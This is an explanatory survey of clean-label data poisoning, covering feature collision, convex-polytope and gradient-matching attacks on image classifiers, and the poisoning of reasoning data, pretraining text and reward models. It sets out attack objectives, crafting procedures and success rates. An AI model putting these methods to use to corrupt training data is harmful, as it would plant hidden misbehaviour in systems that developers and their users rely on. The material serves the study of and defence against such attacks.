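# Shifting a model's concept boundaries with crafted intermediate training examples

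## What is a concept boundary, and what is a bridging example?

Data poisoning means changing what a machine-learning model does by adding or altering examples in its training data. One form of it shifts a concept boundary, which is where a model separates one category from another. A trained model tells "frog" from "aeroplane" by such a boundary rather than by definitions, and the boundary's position depends on which training examples happened to lie near it. Where there were few, a small number of well-placed additions can shift it. A bridging example is an added training example that sits between two categories, so that a label spreads from one towards the other. These additions often look correctly labelled to a person, but after training on them, the model may classify an ordinary, unaltered photograph of an aeroplane as a frog.

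### Representations, boundaries and margins

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another, and the last layer turns the final list into a score for each category. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) uses the activations just before the last layer as the image's representation, because they encode high-level features. In InceptionV3, one of the image networks the paper attacks, this list has 2,048 numbers, so each image is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, called feature space. Two photographs of dogs can lie close together in this space even if almost none of their pixels match.

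What the last layer does in that space is simple. Each category has a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and its score for an input *x* with representation *f*(*x*) is *w* · *f*(*x*) + *b*. The highest score wins. Two categories tie where

(*w*₁ − *w*₂) · *f*(*x*) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂) = 0,

which is the equation of a flat surface. That surface is the concept boundary. Among the raw pixels the same boundary is badly contorted, since the earlier layers are not linear, and this is why most of the attacks are easier to picture in feature space.

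Training determines where the surface goes, but the data usually do not fix its exact position. If the examples of two categories form two clumps with nothing in between, many different surfaces separate them without error. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. A maximum-margin rule selects the surface with the widest margin, which runs midway between the two clumps where they are closest. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, follows this rule in its basic form. Engineers do not normally train neural networks on this rule directly, so the example below illustrates the mechanism but does not model any particular network.

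### An example on a line

Suppose the representation is a single number. The attacker has chosen one input, the target item, and wants the trained model to misclassify it. The item's true category is the source class, and the wrong category that the attacker wants for it is the destination class. (Papers differ on these names. Shafahi and colleagues, for instance, write "base class" for the destination class.)

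Destination-class training examples reach up to 0, and source-class examples start at 10. The maximum-margin rule puts the boundary halfway between them, at 5, so a target item at 7 is correctly classified as source.

Now the attacker adds one destination-class example at 4.5. The label is right, and the old boundary already put that point in the destination class. But it is now the destination-class example closest to the other class, so the midpoint moves to (4.5 + 10) / 2 = 7.25, and the item at 7 moves into the destination class.

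The boundary moves half as far as the outermost destination-class example does, so any such example above 4 would have put the item at 7 on the destination side. A thousand extra examples at −3 would not have moved the boundary, because the rule depends only on the nearest points. If the true division between the categories lies at 5, a correctly labelled destination-class example cannot lie beyond 5, so the boundary cannot pass 7.5 and an item at 8 cannot be reclassified this way. The attack also depends on the empty stretch between the classes, since a single ordinary source-class example at 6 would bring the boundary back from 7.25 to 5.25.

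In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) formally define a test item as attackable if adding some set of correctly labelled examples to the training data makes the learner misclassify it. On a line with a single threshold, only items in the gap between the classes are attackable, and the gap becomes small as ordinary data come in.

The learning rule matters as well as the data, as an example with intervals shows. A learner must find which part of the line from 0 to 1 is positive, when in fact none of it is. Two learners can both fit their training data perfectly but differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. One picks the longest interval that contains no known negative. An attacker can make it label almost any item positive by scattering correctly labelled negatives everywhere except around that item, until the gap around it is the longest one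 left. The other picks the shortest interval that covers the known positives, and is nearly immune.

This reassurance does not hold in higher dimensions. Blum and colleagues proved that the number of training examples a support vector machine needs to leave few items attackable can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the classes lie far apart and the attacker may add only one example. This is a worst-case result, so photographs of dogs and fish may not be arranged this badly. Blum and colleagues also note that correctly labelled additions cannot raise the overall error rate by much, provided that some rule available to the learner classifies everything correctly. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could therefore miss the attack.

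### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Attacks on a model's answers differ first in their timing. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use the name evasion for attacks on a finished model, in which the attacker alters the input. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. A backdoor requires both: the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples and later puts the same pattern, the trigger, into an input to set off the wrong answer. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, draw the line in the same place and class attacks that leave the test input alone as "training-only". The bridging attacks described here are of that type. (Shafahi and colleagues do write that their target item gains a "backdoor" into the destination class,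 but their attack has no trigger.)

Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, which rules out evasion and backdoor attacks. But it can add to the filter's training data by sending email to people inside an organisation.

An attacker who controls the labels can add the target item itself with the wrong label and let the network memorise it, but such an example is easy to spot. In clean-label poisoning, every added example carries the label that a human would give it. Vassilev and colleagues define the term by what the attacker controls, which is the examples but not their labels. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define it by how the result looks to a human labeller. An attack can meet the second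 definition but not the first, since an attacker with full control of the labels may still choose to leave them correct.

The term "clean-label" is harder to apply to text. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned examples that consist of a question, step-by-step reasoning and a final answer. They altered only the reasoning, leaving the question and the correct answer unchanged, and call the attack clean-label. A reviewer who checked only the answers against an answer key would find nothing wrong, though one who read all the reasoning might. *Layer of Truth* (2025) is a clearer case of data that isn't clean-label. It studies models that continue their training on repeated false statements, which are about as close as text comes to wrong labels.

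### What "intermediate" can mean

A bridging example lies between two categories, but "between" has at least three meanings in this literature.

In Shafahi and colleagues' attack, called feature collision, the example looks like one class but has nearly the same representation as an item of another. A person sees a frog and labels it "frog", while the network computes activations close to those of one particular aeroplane. The image looks like the destination class (frog) rather than a blend of the two, but its position in feature space places it in the source class (aeroplane).

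A bridge can also be a series of examples. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked models that train on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, whose labels the model guesses during training. The attacker inserts a series of unlabelled images that begins at a correctly labelled example of the destination class, called the anchor, and blends step by step into the target item. The anchor's label then spreads along the series as the model guesses labels for the images. Carlini compares these images to the "bridge" examples of earlier attacks on clustering algorithms, where added points join two separate clusters into one. The images in the middle may be visible blends of two pictures, but they have no labels that could be incorrect.

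The remaining meaning, which is the loosest, applies to text. Each text is accurate, or at least unobjectionable, on its own, but the collection as a whole changes what the model associates with a concept. No single text has to be an intermediate case. A language model also has no fixed list of categories, so the nearest thing to a boundary is the point at which one answer becomes more probable than another. In *Concept Poisoning*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues imagine science fiction in which people who deal with friendly AIs wear green shirts and evil robots drive blue cars. A model trained on enough of these stories might link green with well-behaved AI, although none of the stories makes a false claim about the world. They intended the technique for evaluating models, not attacking them, and stopped working on it after weak results outside toy cases.

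*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes closer to what an attacker would want. The researchers wrote 60 short prompts and completions for each pair of competing entities. Every completion favours the same entity, but for varying reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of the 60 into the training data and measured which of the two names the model assigned a higher probability in otherwise identical text. These texts are slanted, though, and the stories of Betley and colleagues are fiction. Neither project tests a collection in which every statement is true, so the idea of using only true statements has less direct support than the image attacks do.

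### One item, a subgroup or a whole concept

The smallest goal is to change the class the model assigns to a single item, as Shafahi et al. and Carlini set out to do. Even then, other items may change class too. In the example on the line, every source-class item between 5 and 7.25 changes class along with the one at 7.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) target a whole group of similar inputs. They define a subpopulation as a set of inputs close to each other by some measure of distance, and find one either by matching recorded attributes or by clustering representations. The attacker wants the model to make errors throughout the group and behave normally elsewhere. The errors extend to group members the attacker has never seen, which an attack on one chosen item does not aim for. Their basic method flips labels, so it is not clean-label poisoning,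 but it is relevant to how easily poisoned data can change the label a model assigns to a region of feature space.

The largest-scale attacks target a whole concept. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) poisoned text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. Here, a concept is a keyword for an object or a style, such as "dog" or "anime". A successful attack on "dog" makes the model draw a cat whenever the word appears in a prompt. The attack moves the link between a word and a region of the space of images, with no classifier involved. The simple version mislabels the training data by pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. The refined version shifts only the pictures' features towards the other concept, and the pictures still look normal to the eye.

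### What the attacker knows and controls

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts poisoning attacks by goal, whether the labels are correct, the attacker's knowledge and the training setting. The experiments above differ on all four, and their success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the assumptions behind them.

| Setting | The attacker controls | The attacker knows |
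|---|---|---|
| One item, labelled images (Shafahi and colleagues) | Some added images, not their labels | The network and its parameters, but not the training data |
| One item, unlabelled images (Carlini) | Less than 1% of the unlabelled images | The type of network, the training algorithm and some of the labelled examples |
| A subgroup (Jagielski and colleagues) | A small number of added examples and their labels | Similar data, the training loss and, in most tests, the architecture, but not the parameters or the actual training data |
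| A visual concept (Shan and colleagues) | A small number of image and caption pairs | An open-source text-to-image model, with no access to the victim's training process |
| Reasoning text (Chaudhari and colleagues) | The reasoning in part of a public dataset that the attacker uploads | That developers fine-tune models on such datasets |

Security researchers describe an attacker with full knowledge of the system as white-box and one with little or none as black-box. Under Vassilev and colleagues' definitions, the attacker in *Poison Frogs!* is gray-box, because they know the model but not the training data. Shafahi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers often reuse well-known public networks to extract features. Knowing the network is a substantial advantage for feature collision, though label flipping doesn't require it. An image that lies next to the target item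 in one network's feature space may lie somewhere else in another's, so an attacker without the victim's network has to craft the image on a substitute and hope that both networks represent it similarly.

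## How can one correctly labelled example move the boundary?

An attacker has the easiest time against a developer who trains only part of a network. Developers who reuse a public network often leave every layer but the last exactly as it is and fit a new last layer to their own categories. The representations are then frozen features, since nothing in the new data can change them. An attacker who downloads the same public network can work out in advance where any image will land in feature space. (If the developer retrains every layer, the features shift during training and the attack becomes much harder.)

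### Making two images collide

Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a fish, *t*, to come out as a dog. In the attack that Shafahi and colleagues designed, the attacker picks an ordinary photograph of a dog, *b*, as the anchor example, and searches for the image *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖².

The first term adds up the squared differences between the activations of *x* and those of the fish. It is zero only if the network represents the two images identically. The second term adds up the squared differences between the pixels of *x* and those of the dog, so it keeps the image looking like a dog to whoever labels it. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If β is zero, the fish photograph is a perfect solution, and the attacker would be adding a fish with the label "dog". If β is very large, the solution is close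 to the original dog photograph, which is harmless.

The search starts with the dog picture and repeats two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly to bring the picture's activations closer to the fish's. The second averages the result with the original dog picture, which makes it look more like the original again. Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or sooner if the two sets of activations came within 3 units of each other, which was the smallest distance between the activations of any two of their training images.

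An image can still look like a dog after taking on the representation of a fish, because thousands of tiny pixel changes, each invisible, can all push the activations the same way. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measured this effect in an earlier attack on the same kind of classifier. Their altered training images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in features.

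### What retraining does to the last layer

The crafted image *p* goes into the training data with the label "dog", but a last layer fitted only to ordinary images would classify it as a fish. With the usual loss function, each training step on *p* reduces this error by adding a small multiple of *f*(*p*) to the weights for "dog" and subtracting the same multiple from the weights for "fish". The lead of "dog" over "fish" on any input *x* therefore changes in proportion to *f*(*p*) · *f*(*x*). Since *f*(*t*) is almost equal to *f*(*p*), the lead of "dog" grows almost as much on the fish photograph *t* as on the crafted image, although the photograph is not in the training data.

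If *p* ends up on the dog side at a distance *d* from the boundary, then every point within *d* of *p* in feature space is also on the dog side. The target item *t* therefore changes class whenever ‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*t*)‖ is less than *d*.

The boundary tilts rather than sliding across the fish class as it did on the number line, because the real fish in the training data counteract that shift. A space of 2,048 dimensions has many directions in which ordinary dogs and fish hardly vary, and tilting the boundary along one of them can put a stray point on the other side while nearly all other points stay on the same side. Koh and Liang saw this in their own attack, which moved the training image in a direction of low variance and made the model overfit in that direction.

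### The dog and fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues tested feature collision on InceptionV3 with a new last layer that distinguished dogs from fish. After removing duplicates, they used 900 training photographs of each and 1,099 test photographs, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish. They took each test photograph in turn as the target item, crafted one image against it, added that image to the training data and trained the last layer from a random start. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the retrained models gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Overall test accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and by at most 0.4.

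The boundaries of the poisoned models differed in orientation from that of a model trained on clean data by 23 degrees on average. For scale, two unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions would differ by close to 90 degrees. Most of the rotation appeared during the first pass through the data, which suggests that the attack doesn't need carefully tuned retraining.

Koh and Liang had attacked the same classifier a year earlier, with less success. Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how a slight change to one training example would affect the loss on a test image. By altering one of the 1,800 training images, they flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images, or 57%. Altering two images raised this to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

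Comparing the 57% directly with 100% is a little unfair, because Koh and Liang altered an existing image instead of adding a new one, and allowed only changes too small to affect its 8-bit pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues also succeeded every time in a version where no pixel could change by more than 2 levels out of 255, but that limit is looser than Koh and Liang's.

In one attack, Koh and Liang used a training image closer to the everyday meaning of an intermediate example, a photograph of a dog and a fish together. Their model was less confident about it than about any other training image. By changing this one image invisibly, they flipped the model's prediction on 16 of the 30 test pictures of Koh's dog that they targeted. They found that ambiguous or mislabelled training images were generally effective to attack, because such images have a high loss and strongly influence the model.

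### More weights than examples

Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible, and they explain why they got one. They trained 2,048 weights in the last layer on only 1,801 examples. (With two classes, only the difference between the two lists of weights matters, so there is effectively one list.) If each example supplies one equation, there are more unknowns than equations. As long as the data contain no duplicates, some setting of the weights fits every label, including the label on the added image.

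For more than two classes, their rule is that the number of examples should not exceed the number of features times the number of classes. They tested this by adding 900 cat images. The attack succeeded on all 100 sampled targets, and the model kept 96.4% accuracy on clean test images.

The rule looks too generous. Each extra class adds another list of weights, but it also adds another class that the correct one must outscore on every example. Once there are noticeably more examples than features, no linear last layer can fit every possible assignment of labels, however many classes it has. The three-class experiment was past that point, with 2,700 clean examples and 2,048 features. It probably worked because the features already separated dogs, cats and fish almost perfectly, which left the last layer plenty of freedom to fit one more point.

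The guarantee disappears on a much larger dataset, such as when a developer fits the same 2,048 features to 100,000 photographs. The crafted image is then only one of 100,000 terms in the training loss, and the best last layer may leave it on the wrong side, especially if many real fish lie around it. Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder as the training data grow, for much the same reason. A larger dataset is not a full defence, because the attacker can add more images or choose a target item that lies far from others of its class. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a boundary can move past such an outlier with little effect on anything else.

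### Why closeness is not sufficient

A crafted image can be the nearest training example to the target item, and the model can still classify the target correctly. A two-dimensional example shows this. The classes are now frog (source) and ship (destination), and the developer uses the maximum-margin rule. The target item is a frog represented at (0, 0). The training data contain two frogs, at (−2, −0.5) and (2, −0.5), and some ships, all with a second coordinate of 2 or more.

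First the attacker adds one ship image at (0, 0.9). Although this ship is less than half as far from the target item as either training frog, the target is still classified as a frog. The widest gap is now between the ship, at height 0.9, and the frogs, at height −0.5. This puts the boundary at the horizontal line at height 0.2, and the target is still on the frogs' side. The attacker would have to place the ship below height 0.5 for the target to be classified as a ship.

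Suppose the attacker instead adds two ship images, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Each is more than three times as far from the target item as the image that failed, and farther away than the frogs. Yet the boundary drops to height −0.25, and the model now classifies the target item as a ship. Any straight boundary that puts both added images on the ship side must also put the target item there, because it lies on the line segment between them.

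Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, proved the general version. The convex hull of a set of points is everything that can be written as a weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For two points it is the segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. According to their proposition, the following two statements are equivalent:

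- Every linear classifier that gives all the crafted images the destination label also gives it to the target item.
- The target item's representation lies in the convex hull of the crafted images' representations, so that *f*(*t*) = *c*₁*f*(*x*₁) + … + *c*ₖ*f*(*x*ₖ) for some such weights *c*.

The destination class's lead over any rival class is a linear function of the features plus a constant. If the target item is a weighted average of the crafted images, its lead is the same weighted average of their leads, which is positive because each of their leads is positive. Conversely, if the target item lies outside the hull, it can be separated from the hull by a flat surface halfway between the item and the hull's nearest point, at right angles to the line joining them. So at least one linear classifier fits all the crafted images and still classifies the target item correctly.

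With a single crafted image, the hull is one point, so the guarantee holds only for an exact collision. An attack can still work without the guarantee, as the 1,099 successes show, because training tends to leave some margin around the points it fits. The guarantee requires that the retrained classifier give the crafted images their assigned labels and that the target item lie inside the hull in the developer's feature space, which may differ from the one the attacker used. An attacker cannot be sure of either condition.

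### Attacking a network the attacker cannot see

The second condition was the one Zhu and colleagues cared about most. A collision crafted on one network rarely carries over to another, but a hull is larger than a point, so the target item has a better chance of remaining inside it. Their attack, called Convex Polytope, uses a collection of substitute networks *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ that the attacker trains. It adjusts the crafted images *x*ⱼ, within a limit on pixel changes, to minimise

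½ Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(*t*) − Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *f*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ)‖² / ‖*f*ᵢ(*t*)‖².

This is the distance from the target item to a weighted average of the crafted images, summed over all the substitute networks. Dividing by ‖*f*ᵢ(*t*)‖² stops networks with large activations from dominating the sum. The weights *c*ᵢⱼ can differ between networks, so the target item need not have the same position in every hull.

Zhu and colleagues tested the Convex Polytope attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 18 substitute networks to craft five ship images, then put these in a set of 500 images used to train a network's last layer. The aim was to make the network classify a particular frog as a ship, and they repeated the test with 50 different frogs. They attacked eight networks whose parameters the attacker didn't have, including two with designs not used among the substitutes.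 Feature collision, also optimised over all the substitutes at once, never succeeded more than half the time on any network. Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more on most of them.

Surrounding the target item also made the images look less suspicious. Feature collision has to match every activation in every substitute network, and with so many constraints the search often made the target item visible in the picture. When the researchers used photographs of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one and almost a whole fish in another. Convex Polytope left hardly any such traces.

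Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bullseye Polytope* that once the target item has crossed into the hull, the quantity above is zero and nothing draws the item deeper. It tends to stop just inside the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. They therefore set every weight to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of crafted images, so that the search aims for the centre of the group. This also removes the slowest part of the calculation, cutting the average time to craft five images from 1,002 minutes to 47. Success against unseen networks rose by about 7 percentage points in a version that averages several randomised passes through each substitute, which takes 88 minutes.

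They tried nine sets of unequal weights to check that centring was responsible, and not just fixing the weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were closer to equal, especially against unfamiliar network designs.

They also looked at the failures. The main cause was that some genuine frogs in the training data lay so close to the target item that the classifier kept it with them. Often it put a few of the crafted ships in the frog class as well. After retraining on five crafted images, the classifiers gave these images their own label only 84% of the time, so the first condition of the guarantee fails fairly often in practice. Larger pixel changes did little to help beyond a modest size, but going from five crafted images to ten raised the success rate from 42.5% to 57.75%, since they could then outnumber the real frogs nearby. (Filters that compare each training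 example's label with its neighbours' exploit this same crowding.)

Aghakhani and colleagues extended the attack from a single photograph to an object. They averaged the features of five photographs of a car from different angles and centred the crafted images on that average. The attack still needed only five crafted images, and the model misclassified about half of the photographs from angles the attacker had not used. That was about 16 percentage points more than when the attacker worked from a single photograph.

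### Success rates under common conditions

These numbers come from different set-ups, some of which favour the attacker. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, for example, the substitutes and the victim learned from the same 48,000 images. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on entirely separate images, both Convex Polytope and their own method fell to between 20% and 25%.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the attacks under the same rules. For CIFAR-10, the developer takes a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on a related dataset, freezes it, and fits a last layer to 2,500 images. The attacker supplies 25 of those images, can change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, and has only one network to work with. A second test uses Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, and 250 crafted images. Aghakhani and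 colleagues later added the case where the developer's network has the same design as the attacker's but different parameters.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, same network | CIFAR-10, same design, different parameters | CIFAR-10, other designs | Tiny ImageNet, same network | Tiny ImageNet, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
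| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack when the attacker has the developer's exact network. Without that network, all three attacks mostly fail, and knowing its design helps very little. Zhu and colleagues did better using 18 substitute networks and allowing pixel changes about three times as large. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) similarly concludes that clean-label attacks typically require elaborate optimisation, detailed knowledge of the model or substitute data.

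Feature collision's 22% success rate is far below 100%, even though the attacker had 25 images instead of one. By Shafahi and colleagues' rule, the last layer should have been able to fit these images, because ResNet-18's 512 features and the ten classes give 5,120 weights for 2,500 examples. But there were about five times as many examples as features, which is another reason to doubt the rule. The images were also far smaller, which left fewer pixels to adjust, and this time the developer trained with random flips and crops. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that flips and crops alone can greatly weaken an attack. Convex Polytope succeeded 88% of the time when they recreated its original conditions, but 19% when they added flips and crops.

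An average also hides large differences between target items. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how consistently clean models classified each test image, across many training runs and at every stage of training. They then attacked the most and least consistent images in nearly the same frozen ResNet-18 set-up, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the most consistent images and 28.4% of the least consistent. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. By the end of training, every clean model classified all these images correctly, so a developer who looked only at the final predictions would not have known which were vulnerable.

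### Frozen modern encoders

Developers today are more likely to add a last layer to an encoder such as CLIP, a network trained on a vast number of captioned images. The mechanism also works on at least some of these encoders, but direct repetitions of the one-image experiment on them are hard to find. Xu and colleagues leave foundation models, the large general-purpose networks, to future work. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, still use CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet to test their defence against feature collision and Bullseye Polytope.

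Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a related attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. They froze encoders that had learned from unlabelled images, a common way to train newer encoders, and tried to lower the last layer's overall accuracy. Adding poisoned images equal to 3% of the training data cut accuracy by 29.5 points when the last layer used the encoder's own training images, and by 39.4 points when it used a different dataset. Those poisoned images looked meaningless to people. When the images had to look natural, one version of the attack cut accuracy by only 2.5 and 4.4 points. Keeping the images ordinary-looking can therefore make an attack much weaker, but these results don't show that a targeted attack would fail, because lowering overall accuracy is harder than moving one item across the boundary.

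*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant modern test, attacked image generators at the stage of training where they learn from human preferences between pairs of pictures. Developers often use a reward model for this, which scores pictures as a person would, and many reward models are built on a frozen CLIP or a similar encoder, BLIP. The attacker submits a picture that looks harmless and fits its prompt, but whose features match those of an unwanted concept, and pairs it with a visibly worse picture. Annotators honestly prefer the first, and the reward model learns to favour the unwanted concept.

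Duan and colleagues report success rates of up to 96.88% across their attack goals. Their attack is a backdoor, because the unwanted concept appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. The success rates therefore don't measure how often an unaltered photograph would change class. The results are still good evidence that an attacker can make features collide in a frozen modern encoder if they know which encoder the developer uses. Many public encoders have between several hundred and two thousand features, so a developer who fits a last layer to a few hundred labelled images would have fewer examples than features, as in the dog and fish experiment.

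## What changes when the whole network is retrained?

In end-to-end training, the developer retrains every layer, so the representations change along with the boundary. The target item can then change class because either the boundary or the item's representation has moved.

The destination class's lead over the source class on the target item *t* is *w* · *f*(*t*) + *b*, where *w* and *b* are the differences between the two classes' weights and constants. If retraining turns *w*, *b* and *f* into *w*′, *b*′ and *f*′, the lead changes by the sum of two parts:

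- Boundary shift: (*w*′ − *w*) · *f*(*t*) + (*b*′ − *b*)
- Representation shift: *w*′ · (*f*′(*t*) − *f*(*t*))

When the features are frozen, the model's representations of inputs can't change, so the attacker has to move the boundary. End-to-end training also lets the representations shift, and that shift can account for most of the attack's effect.

### Why a single collision fails

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They crafted one frog image with nearly the same representation as a particular aeroplane, added it to the training data and retrained every layer. The attack failed. Retraining moved the crafted frog's representation back among those of ordinary frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed among those of other aeroplanes, and the decision boundary barely rotated.

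Their explanation is that a collision exploits flaws in the early layers, which respond strongly to faint pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person. Because the crafted image is labelled "frog", training reduces the loss by correcting the early layers until they no longer respond to these patterns in the same way, and the network then processes the image as a picture of a frog. Developers do much the same deliberately in adversarial training, a defence against evasion in which they train a network on altered images with correct labels.

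### Moving the item instead of the boundary

To prevent this correction, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target item into each frog image at 30% opacity. The network could not easily learn to ignore this copy. They then ran the usual search for a collision. They made 50 such images, each from a different photograph.

To keep the aeroplane in its own class, the network would have to find features that separate it from 50 different frog images, each containing a trace of the aeroplane. In these experiments, it generally could not. As retraining moved the crafted images back towards the frogs, it also moved the aeroplane across the boundary. The boundary turned by only fractions of a degree, compared with an average of 23 degrees in the dog and fish experiment with frozen features.

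Some of that contrast may come from differences in how the experiments were set up. The AlexNet started from trained weights and made ten passes through the data at a very low learning rate, so its last layer had little opportunity to turn. In the dog and fish experiment, the last layer started from random weights. The plots of feature space are better evidence for the mechanism because they show the aeroplane itself moving across the boundary.

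With 50 crafted images, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 random trials. Success rose with the number of crafted images and fell when the overlay was fainter. The attack also made the network classify 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes as frogs. This rose to 70% for outliers, defined as the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence.

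The attack needed more than the overlay. Shafahi and colleagues removed the ingredients of one successful attack one at a time. The attack failed without the overlay, without the search for a collision, and when all the crafted images came from the same photograph.

The term "clean-label" also fits less well here, because the overlay can be visible. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, a 30% overlay is often hard to make out, but a 50% overlay is noticeable. The traces were easier to see in frogs blended with aeroplanes than in dogs blended with birds. The attacker also had the advantage of knowing the trained weights the developer started from. A network that starts from random weights is harder to attack, because it has not yet learned a representation that the attacker can use to craft a collision.

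### Simulating the developer's training

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, dropped the collision objective and worked directly on what the attacker wants. Call the loss on the target item, when given the wrong label, the adversarial loss, *A*. The attacker needs crafted images *X* such that a network trained on them ends up with a low *A*. Solving this exactly would mean working through an entire training run for each adjustment to the images, so they simulated just two training steps:

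θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇*T*(θ₀, *X*)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇*T*(θ₁, *X*)

Here θ is all the network's weights, *T* is the ordinary training loss and α is the step size. The attacker then changes the pixels of *X* in the direction that lowers *A*(θ₂), and repeats the process 60 times.

Images crafted on a single network did not work on others, so Huang and colleagues used 24 networks at different stages of training, restarting each from new random weights when it reached the end of its schedule. Two training steps were not enough to change the target item's class. In one test, crafting lowered *A* from about 9 to about 4, but the item changes class only when *A* is below zero. Networks trained in full on these images still misclassified the item, because the small effects added up over many steps.

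When Huang and colleagues repeated Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 crafted images among 50,000. It also worked without an overlay. In this easier setting, the network had already trained on clean data and the attacker had its weights. Networks trained from scratch required many more crafted images. With 500 among 50,000, success ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded against networks trained from scratch in their tests, however many images they used.

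Their plots of feature space again show the target item moving. In one fine-tuning attack with five crafted images, none of the five lay near the item or even in its class, yet the item crossed the boundary. In an attack with 50 images on a network trained from scratch, the item drifted steadily towards the destination class over 200 passes through the data. The crafted images in that attack did share features with the item, but not in the last layer before the classifier, where a collision attack would match them. They lay among the source class in the earlier layers of the trained network and joined their own class only in that last layer.

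Since the attacker can choose any goal for *A*, the crafted images don't have to come from the destination class. Huang and colleagues altered photographs of birds to stop the network from classifying another bird as a bird, as someone might alter their own photographs to avoid recognition later. This worked on every attempt for birds and 95% of the time for aeroplanes, although the altered photographs had to make up 10% of the training data.

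### Matching gradients

Simulating training on 24 networks is expensive. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method, which needs only one trained network. It uses gradients, the lists of numbers that specify how a loss changes as each weight changes. Let *g* be the gradient of the training loss and *a* the gradient of the adversarial loss *A*. A training step replaces θ with θ − α*g*, and for a small step

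*A*(θ − α*g*) ≈ *A*(θ) − α *a* · *g* = *A*(θ) − α‖*a*‖‖*g*‖ cos γ,

where γ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle is below 90 degrees, cos γ is positive, and a small enough step that reduces the training loss also reduces the adversarial loss. The developer then trains the network towards the attacker's goal without knowing it.

How small the step must be depends on curvature. If *a* changes at most *C* times as fast as the weights do, the error in the approximation is at most ½α²*C*‖*g*‖², so *A* is certain to fall when α < 2‖*a*‖ cos γ / (*C*‖*g*‖). (Geiping and colleagues use a stricter version of this condition. The statement in their main text has the ratio of the gradient lengths upside down, but their proof has it right.)

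The attacker therefore adjusts the crafted images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as *a*. Feature collision is close to a special case of this method. A training step on an image changes the last layer's weights by a multiple of the image's representation, so a collision already aligns the gradients in that layer. Gradient matching aligns them across every layer, so it doesn't depend on the early layers staying fixed.

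The derivation requires the gradients to stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights. The crafted images also supply only a small part of each training step. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training. On clean data it was positive at first and then turned negative, as expected when training moves the item towards its true class. On poisoned data it stayed positive to the end.

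Ordinary training practices could still make the attack fail. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded every time when the developer trained on the images as they were, but only 32.5% of the time when the developer randomly flipped and cropped them. Applying similar random changes while crafting the poisoned images raised that rate to 91.25%.

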